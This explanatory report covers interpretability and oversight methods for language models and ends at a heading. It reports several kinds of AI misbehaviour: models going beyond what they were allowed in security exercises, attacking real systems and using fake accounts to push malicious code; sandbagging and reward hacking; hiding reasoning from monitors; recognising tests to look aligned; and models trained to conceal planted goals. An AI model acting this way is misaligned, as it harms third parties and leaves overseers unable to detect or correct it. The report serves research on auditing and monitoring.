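Nobody knows the correct explanation of how a real language model works, so researchers cannot check a proposed explanation against it. Some benchmarks therefore use artificial cases. InterpBench, described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a method can recover algorithms that researchers have planted in a network. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) compares how well methods locate circuits and the variables they use, on controlled tasks such as arithmetic. Such benchmarks can expose a bad method, but Štefánik and colleagues think they are too controlled to contribute much to understanding the most powerful models.

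Another approach is to judge an explanation by what it predicts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's mechanisms should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One test is to predict the result of an intervention, but predicting what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs is usually more useful to the people who rely on the model.

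Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how hundreds of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, would behave on unfamiliar data. They used artificial tasks in which any of several rules would give perfect results in training. As an illustration, if the largest number always came last in the training lists, a model might learn to choose either the largest number or the last one, and only a list with the largest number elsewhere would reveal which. They used each model's attention patterns on familiar data to successfully predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar data.

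When the researchers disabled parts of the models, however, they found that a pattern that reliably predicted a rule could suppress that rule rather than cause it. An auditor could use such a pattern as a warning, but a developer who removed it to get rid of the rule might strengthen the rule instead. Finding the pattern also required comparing many similar models, and a bank may have only one.

Štefánik and colleagues proposed a harder test for 2026, using models that compete in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO). Entrants would receive a difficult mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, such as different side lengths in a question about a triangle. They would have to predict whether the model would still solve most of the altered versions. The plan was to use 150 problems for training and keep 30 private for the final test. With at least eight models,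 the private problems would give about 240 test cases.

Two simple methods served as a starting point and were tried on one model with about 8 billion weights. A probe predicted correctly 58% of the time, and a method based on signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were wide, at 7.5 and 10 percentage points. Neither method traces a circuit, so a team could win the competition without explaining how any model solves a problem. Predictions based on a model's internals are most valuable for situations that nobody can reproduce in advance. If the altered problems are easy to produce, it is simpler to run the model on them.

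### Automating the analysis

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that makes attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Since then, other researchers have been able to repeat and extend Anthropic's work. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, later published replications of the method. Researchers have also tried using language models to interpret the graphs, to reduce the hours people spend doing so.

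*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to identify the main concepts in a prompt and write four or five variations with the same structure but different content. For the Dallas question, these could ask about other cities. A feature active for every city needs a different label from one active only for Dallas. The method replaces some of the guesswork in labelling with an experiment. But the graphs, made for Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, still hold attention fixed, so the labels cannot explain why the model attends to some words more than others.

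*ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process. The program traces the connections, sorts them into 64 groups by what activates them and what they affect, and has a language model describe each group. Its test case was again the capitals of American states, for which researchers had already found similar two-step circuits by hand in Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. The program's descriptions can be checked against these known circuits, but this is a weaker test of how it would perform on the bank's network, where nobody has traced the circuit first and a wrong description could look as convincing as a right one.

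## Does a model's written reasoning show how it decided?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. A person can read it in minutes, whereas tracing a single circuit takes hours. If a bank used such a model to assess mortgage applications, an auditor could search thousands of these texts for remarks about addresses in poor districts.

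What a reader can learn from a model's written reasoning depends on how the model uses the text. When Haiku gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, it already had the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use it to work out the answer.

### Why a model may need to write

Within a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The last layer produces a token, which goes back into the first layer along with the rest of the text. A result from a late layer can therefore reach an early layer only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text, which the model uses as working memory.

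Suppose a task has 200 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a model has 60 layers that can each do one step. The model can do at most 60 steps before it writes a token, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least three times. Real layers don't divide the work so neatly, but they still limit how many steps the model can do before writing a token. Adding 36 and 59 takes far fewer steps, and Haiku did it without writing down any intermediate results.

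The model has to use the text, but that doesn't guarantee that people can understand it, since the words could have acquired private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly avoid this because they learned to write from human text and tend to use words as people do. The text can also omit any reasoning the model can do without writing it down, which could include the part an inspector most wants to see.

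Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity and consider it a less reliable basis for inspection than necessity. Deciding on a loan from ten or so figures is a short task that a model could do without writing out its reasoning, so the bank's auditor would depend on the model's tendency to write it out anyway, which further training could change.

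Researchers can test whether a particular sentence matters by having the model write the rest of its reasoning again many times, starting once from just before the sentence and once from just after it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests about 100 repetitions from each point. For a refused applicant, the calculation would be:

effect of the sentence = share of refusals with it − share of refusals without it

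If the model refuses her in 40 of 100 runs that start before a remark about her address and in 85 of 100 that start after it, the remark raises the chance of refusal by 45 percentage points. This is good evidence that the remark matters, but the test cannot detect a reason the model never wrote down.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

No chain of thought can be completely faithful, because no readable text could describe the billions of multiplications a model performs. Monitorability, a less demanding standard, is how well a reader can use the text to predict or detect what the model is doing.

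Written reasoning can help an inspector even when it doesn't faithfully show how the model decided. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" first. That remark is enough to alert a reader, even if the rest of the text explains almost nothing about how the model wrote its code. Reasoning could also be faithful but useless to an inspector, if it recorded every important step in a shorthand that nobody else understood.

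Reading a model's reasoning can also show what it took into account, which its actions may not reveal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's flagship model. In a set of runs chosen as likely to provoke violations, Astra always considered in its reasoning which targets the rules allowed, but it often went on to attack others. Its actions alone would not have shown whether it had overlooked the limits or disregarded them. Astra also often wrote that the exercise might be a simulation, so it is unclear whether it would do the same in a real network.

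Companies can't have people read every chain of thought, so they use automated monitors to read the text and flag suspicious cases. Monitorability, or how well the text lets a monitor catch problems, is still difficult to measure cheaply. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade the text on legibility, or whether a reader can follow it, and coverage, or whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. These grades can identify garbled or missing reasoning. They are less useful for catching plausible reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model decided, because it could still get top marks.

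### Experiments with hints

To test whether models leave out real influences on their answers, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice. The second time, they add a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches from C to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Some models would have switched anyway, because their answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model chooses B in 10% of runs without the hint and in 60% with it. The hint then accounts for about 50 of the 60 percentage points, but nobody can be sure which individual answers it changed.

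The best-known experiment of this kind is from 2025, when Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which learn in training to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using the hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced newer open-weight models, and looked for mentions of it in both the reasoning and the final answer:

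| Reasoning | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| mentions the hint | mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| mentions the hint | omits it | 55.4% |
| omits the hint | mentions it | 0.5% |
| omits the hint | omits it | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer mentioned it in only about 33%. The gap was wider for some models. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. An applicant who received only the bank's final letter would miss most of what an auditor could find in the reasoning.

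These figures don't show that models have become more than twice as likely since 2025 to disclose that they followed a hint. The models and hints differ, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* counts references to the hint by keyword. A model that writes "the expert says B, but I'll work it out myself" has mentioned the hint without saying that it followed it. Keyword lists can also be very broad. The one in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) includes "observe" and "note that", which are common in any reasoning.

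*Lie to Me* shows that estimates of faithfulness depend heavily on how it is measured. When a Claude Sonnet model judged the responses, 69.7% counted as faithful, compared with 82.6% under a method that combined word patterns with another language model. For hints that invited the model to agree with someone, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Models also acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. A loan officer's remark that he "had a bad feeling" about an applicant might therefore influence a model without appearing among the reasons it gives.

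Asking the model directly is not a good substitute. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* asked the model afterwards whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had affected its reasoning. This question suggests there was a hint, so a model that says yes may only be agreeing with the questioner.

### Which design choices keep the reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call chain-of-thought monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. It works on current models, whereas they think methods that examine a network's internals need further breakthroughs before they can reliably oversee AI agents. The value of monitoring depends on how developers train reasoning models. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so it puts little pressure on the written reasoning to look acceptable.

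The incentive changes if developers grade the reasoning too. Suppose they penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. It can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. Less obvious choices can have a similar effect:

- Rewarding short reasoning may teach the model to skip steps that a reader needs.
- Training answers to look good may also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.
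- If people who rate answers can see the reasoning, their ratings may reward reasoning that looks good.

Even if developers don't train the reasoning text directly, models rewarded only for correct answers may drift away from readable English with enough training, because nothing rewards them for staying readable.

An even greater threat is latent reasoning, in which a model passes vectors from one step to the next instead of writing words. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks the field will probably adopt it eventually, because vectors can hold much more information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. The model would no longer need to write intermediate results, and inspectors would have no text to read unless someone learned to translate the vectors.

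Because of these risks, Korbak and colleagues advise developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability declines during training, for example, a developer could return to an earlier version of the model. Anthropic (2025) reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

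Korbak and colleagues think a developer could reasonably train a model's reasoning directly if doing so made the model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. They make no recommendation on whether the public should see the reasoning. Users could report problems, but companies would then feel pressure to make the reasoning look safe. Showing the applicant the bank model's reasoning could therefore make it less informative to the auditor.

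### How the newest models compare

GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's own tests. In each test Astra did a task, and a second model read its reasoning and answered a question about it. The question might be whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, how it had solved a mathematical problem or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor's score is:

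score = share of positive cases it detects × share of negative cases it correctly clears

A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything detects all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores zero.

Monitors scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra's reasoning contained less evidence and was sometimes empty or nearly so. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. It remained in two others, including a version of the hint experiment in which a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra's reasoning gave grounds that appeared independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers in that test still acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. Acknowledging an influence in the answer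 is evidently separate from acknowledging it in the reasoning, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

OpenAI also tested Astra without letting it write any reasoning, and it completed far more tasks this way than earlier models had. Some tasks required an immediate number, so it could not reason in the answer instead. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that Astra may be able to manage tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. OpenAI has no plans to offer this setting to users, but the result weakens the working-memory argument because fewer tasks now require the model to write out its reasoning.

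Astra can also control the form of its reasoning much better than Sol. When told to follow a rule such as using only lower-case letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI treats this as an early warning, since a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to make it misleading. Monitors sometimes missed misbehaviour when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, although OpenAI thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

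Nobody has established why monitorability fell. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the text, so avoiding such pressure was apparently not enough to preserve monitorability. Another possible cause is recurrent depth, which runs some of a network's layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This allows more reasoning without text, the kind of change Korbak and colleagues warned about. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI attributes little or none of the loss to recurrent depth, a claim the post's author doubts. Outsiders cannot easily determine the cause without access to the model.

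OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that it respects safety restrictions better than Sol, but those tests depend partly on the chain of thought. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed these signs and still found about 57% fewer serious problems with Astra than with Sol. But OpenAI could exclude only the tasks where a model had written down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less than Sol does.

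The evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is less specific. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the danger from its models is low, starting from the claim that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic found these capabilities stronger in Mythos 5.2, but not strong enough to overturn the argument. Covert capabilities include more than solving problems without written reasoning, so this finding alone does not show that Mythos 5.2 needs its chain of thought less. Any such change would affect more than the few organisations with access to Mythos, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the publicly available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

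OpenAI expects that if future models show similar declines, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to unfamiliar situations. It is also investigating alternatives to reading a model's written reasoning, including monitors that read the model's activations.

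## Has looking inside found problems that outside testing missed?

Looking inside has sometimes found problems that outside testing missed. In the clearest case, Anthropic's tests detected misbehaviour in a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only after researchers altered its activations. But in a trial with 56 models that each had a planted fault, investigators with the best tools for outside testing found more of the faults than investigators who could look inside. The comparison matters more now that some of the newest models write down less of their reasoning.

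### Finding a planted objective

An audit that finds nothing is hard to judge because nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Researchers address this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and others try to discover how.

In a 2025 game at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and trained it not to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it.

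That score doesn't show that the teams needed white-box tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says sparse autoencoders are good for extracting a hidden goal, among other things (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). But Marks and colleagues also introduced a black-box technique that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when it answers as the assistant may still reveal it when it writes as the user.

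Another 2025 game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, used models that deliberately underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers could not identify these models with black-box access alone. A sandbagging model's wrong answers can look just like a weaker model's. This shows that outside testing can miss a problem, but not that looking inside would have found it.

Outside testing is weakest when a model misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger. Suppose a model sabotages code only if the prompt contains a certain sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Trying all 10¹⁶ possible sequences at a million a second would take more than 300 years. Orgad and colleagues question whether auditors can check for hidden triggers through black-box testing alone. Researchers have built probes that detect when a model with a planted trigger is about to misbehave. Because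 a probe reads the activations for a particular input, it can raise an alarm when the trigger appears but cannot prove beforehand that no trigger exists.

### A model that recognised its tests

When Anthropic ran its existing misalignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

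Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to weaken this recognition. They ran the model on a single pair of contrasting prompts and took the difference between the activations as the direction for "this is a test":

d = h(test-like prompt) − h(other prompt)  

When the researchers subtracted this direction during the original tests, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The tests alone had missed this behaviour, and the researchers exposed it without understanding much about how the model recognised a test.

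Steering could also have caused the misbehaviour by disturbing something unrelated to test recognition, a problem that Nanda and colleagues call a core difficulty of such work. Researchers can check for this by pushing the activations equally far in random directions. If that raises the rate of misbehaviour just as much, the new behaviour probably has little to do with recognising tests. The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves for customers, because it comes from artificial scenarios and the steering removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested.

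More realistic tests might have revealed the same problem without access to the model's internals. But tests are hard to keep realistic because models get better at spotting invented data and staged obstacles. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that fooled one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI studied models that often "metagame" (roughly, reason about what a test measures) and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. An inspector who finds signs of test awareness therefore knows that a result is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

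### Investigating real incidents

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

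Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause could be improved training, or the newer models could have detected that they were being evaluated. Steering like that used on Sonnet 4.5 could help decide between these explanations. If the newer models still behaved well with their test awareness suppressed, training would be the likelier cause.

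Anthropic has investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target, which made the task impossible. It tried to leave the exercise eight times, failed, and then attacked an outside organisation's machine.

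How worrying this is depends heavily on whether the model knew what it was doing. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning text. The article also reports that when Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it described the machine as a purpose-built target in 79% of its answers. In the other 21%, it accepted that the machine was real but thought it was part of the exercise.

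Both kinds of evidence suggest a mistake about the target, but both consist of what the model wrote. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it did addition, which is a reason for caution about the model's answers when questioned. White-box tools could be used to check the activations separately for signs that the model took the machine to be a stranger's while its text assumed otherwise. Lindsey notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which makes them a natural use for interpretability.

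Anthropic found the four incidents by searching transcripts, which didn't require white-box access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is conducting an independent investigation. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide-ranging access for an initial eight weeks, including to further transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

### Turning activations into words

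A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and a sparse autoencoder produces features that someone still has to label. Several newer tools produce words directly.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor could give it the activations the bank's model computed while reading an applicant's address, and ask what the model was inferring about the applicant. Unlike with a probe, the auditor wouldn't need labelled examples of the inference.

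A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder but uses a written description instead of a list of features. One model, the verbaliser, describes the activations, and another tries to rebuild them from the description. If the rebuilding succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activations, but some of its statements may still be false. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a reader cannot trace a statement to the part of the activations that produced it, and that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts an inspector wants to monitor. For example, the verbaliser might correctly detect "poor district" and add "so she is a bad risk" because the two often go together in text.

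A third tool, the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, doesn't need a second language model. It builds on an older method called the logit lens. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a table, U, to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same table to activations from an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at once. But earlier layers may represent concepts differently, so the result can be gibberish. In outline, the Jacobian lens translates the activations first:

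logit lens: token scores = U h  
Jacobian lens: token scores = U J h

J is a table of gradients that records how much later activations change, on average, when each activation at the chosen layer increases slightly. Researchers calculate it from many positions in text. The highest-scoring tokens name concepts that the model represents at that layer, even if it never writes them.

Noise can distort the average. Suppose one entry in the table is 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in three groups of positions, but −7 in a noisy fourth group of the same size. The average is −1, which has the wrong sign. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that calculates a separate table for each group of similar activations and learns how much weight to give each table. In practice, it mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. They report that it more reliably reveals the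 intermediate results in a model's reasoning, but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

All these outputs are easier to read than a list of activations, so readers can more easily forget that they are post-hoc explanations. An oracle's fluent answer can be plausible but unfaithful. The lens has no verbaliser that could produce a false explanation, but its single table per layer can only approximate what the rest of the network does with the activations.

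### A comparison in which black-box tools won

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools under the same conditions. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invented citations on AI safety, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

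Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. All of them then learned not to confess, by either a milder method or a stricter one that explicitly penalised confessions. Using every combination of these methods for each of the fourteen behaviours produced 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten guesses to be correct. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools:

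| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| chat, plus having the model continue a raw text | 58.0% |
| chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The middle three rows are black-box tools. They worked this well only when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools gave no advantage over ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

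White-box tools had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had been trained less strictly to conceal their behaviour. On models trained more strictly to conceal it, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

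One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific legislation. Using ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, which prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight attempts. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. But when that model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which allowed the agent to discover the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

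Sometimes a tool found evidence that the agent failed to understand. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming problems, which might have led a human expert to check for this kind of cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead.

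The comparison may understate what white-box tools can do. The autoencoder and the oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the helper model used the agent's hints to write new prompts. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of particular laws might leave no trace in the activations for a generic question. Having the model continue a raw text also suits models that learned their behaviour from documents. Nobody knows whether future models will acquire their faults similarly. Sheshadri and colleagues add that this kind of narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make all their results too optimistic.

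The black-box tools lost their advantage on the models that hid their behaviour best, which had learned from examples and had the stricter training in concealment. The average success rate on these models was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

Other comparisons often favour simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which prompting and further training often changed a model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods. Julian Minder and colleagues found an exception. They gave an AI agent a model's activations from before and after additional training, and it identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This method requires both versions of the model, which a developer normally has, but an outside auditor may receive only the finished one.

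### Why a detector is not a guarantee

Many proposals for white-box inspection involve a monitor that reads activations while a model is in use and raises an alarm when it detects, say, deception. Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Let p be the share of cases that are bad, c the share of bad cases the monitor catches and f the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Then:

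share of alarms that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million cases:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad cases | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless cases | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106. A company that shut down its model at every alarm would almost always do so for nothing, and staff who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

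The monitor is still useful because it narrows a million cases to about 10,000 that deserve a closer look. If a second monitor with the same error rates checked only those, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag about 90 bad cases and 100 harmless ones. Nearly half of the final alarms would then be correct, but the two monitors together would miss ten bad cases instead of five. But two monitors that read the same activations would probably make some of the same mistakes, so combining a white-box monitor with one that reads the model's text is likely to work better.

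*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for security incidents in about 481 million transcripts. A simple program scanned them for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would need about 85 working years, so Claude read them instead. It found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Internet use is often harmless, so most of the flagged transcripts were not false alarms in the usual sense. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access.

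The 95% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because researchers can measure it only on misbehaviour they already know about. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases and still miss a model that deceives more strategically. Catching most cases may be good enough for minor misbehaviour, but five missed cases in a million are too many if a single one could do great harm.

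### Two leading teams change course

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts with a practical problem, such as a model that behaves differently when tested, and tries the simplest methods first.

Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on them, mainly comparing how accurately different designs reconstructed activations. The designs improved, but the researchers learned less about what autoencoders were good for from this work than from trying to use them, as in the comparison with probes that led them to give autoencoders lower priority. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, too, autoencoders did no better than the direction derived from one pair of prompts.

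The team also thought the subject had changed, because models now reason at length and act over many steps, which most existing methods handle badly. Networks can compensate when a researcher disables one of their parts, which makes the results of such experiments hard to interpret. But recent models show behaviour that earlier ones did not, such as awareness of being tested, so researchers can now study it directly. The team still regards full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but thinks most additional researchers would achieve more with practical work.

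Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

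Lindsey emphasises demand more than disappointment. Written reasoning may become less reliable as evidence, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. Monitors that read activations could partly replace written reasoning. Anthropic also needs to explain real incidents to the public, including models' attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team will continue some basic research into how models think and generalise.

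*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this approach will favour the wrong work. Interpretability methods take more effort than black-box ones, but researchers judge both by the same practical results. Researchers will therefore keep the methods that do best on those results, whether or not they help anyone understand a model. AuditBench partly supports this argument, since it rewards correct guesses about a model's behaviour but not explanations of the mechanism behind it.

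Nanda and colleagues reply that a practical test can also require understanding. They suggest asking researchers to find a minimal change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. Success would be evidence that the researchers know why the model deceives, and a developer could use that knowledge to fix the model. But researchers may understand a model well enough to pass such tests and still know nothing about faults that nobody has thought to test for.

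## Do models simple enough to read lose accuracy?

Readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones on data in tables, such as credit or hospital records, but they usually do much worse on images, sound and language. If a bank can replace its network with a short list of rules, it doesn't need probes or circuits to find out why it refused an applicant.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin set out the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a paper she released in 2018 and published in 2019. Her argument has three steps:

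1. A separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If it matched everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. For tables of meaningful inputs, such as age or the number of late payments, a readable model often predicts as well as an opaque one.
3. For high-stakes decisions, organisations should therefore not use an opaque model where a readable one performs equally well.

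The first step is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. If the imitation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the model in one case out of ten, and a loan officer cannot tell which cases those are. But an explanation of a single decision can be true without reproducing the model. Rudin herself describes a readable model with hundreds of separate grounds for refusing a loan, and the bank needs to show a refused applicant only the one that applied.

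The third step depends on the second, which is an empirical claim. Rudin suggested making the conclusion a legal rule, or at least requiring companies that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable ones.

### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case decides it. A bank's list might refuse anyone with a recent default, then anyone whose debts exceed half her income, and approve everyone else. To learn a list from past cases, a program looks for the one that minimises

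share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule must reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin gives a five-item example that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. People aged 18 to 24 at release get one point, as do people with at least two earlier arrests, while those aged 40 or over lose one. Someone released at 22 with two earlier arrests, and no points from the other items, scores 2, which corresponds to an estimated risk of 73.1%, compared with 26.9% for a score of 0. Doctors have long made such systems by hand, but a program can search directly for the best point values.

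A generalised additive model (GAM) learns a separate curve for each input and adds up their values. For an outcome with probability p, the formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ sets the average risk and each f is the curve for one input x. A total of 0 means a probability of 50%, and −2.2 means about 10%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is the special case where every curve is a straight line. A straight line makes the predicted risk of reoffending fall at the same rate with age throughout, whereas a curve can fall steeply at first and then level off.

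A GAM adds up the separate effects of its inputs, so it cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of inputs. In the earlier credit-score example, good income alone added 20 points and low debt alone added 10, but the two together added 50. A GAM cannot include the extra 20 points. An extended version, the GA2M, adds terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of inputs, each of which people can read as a coloured map.

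### Asthma and pneumonia

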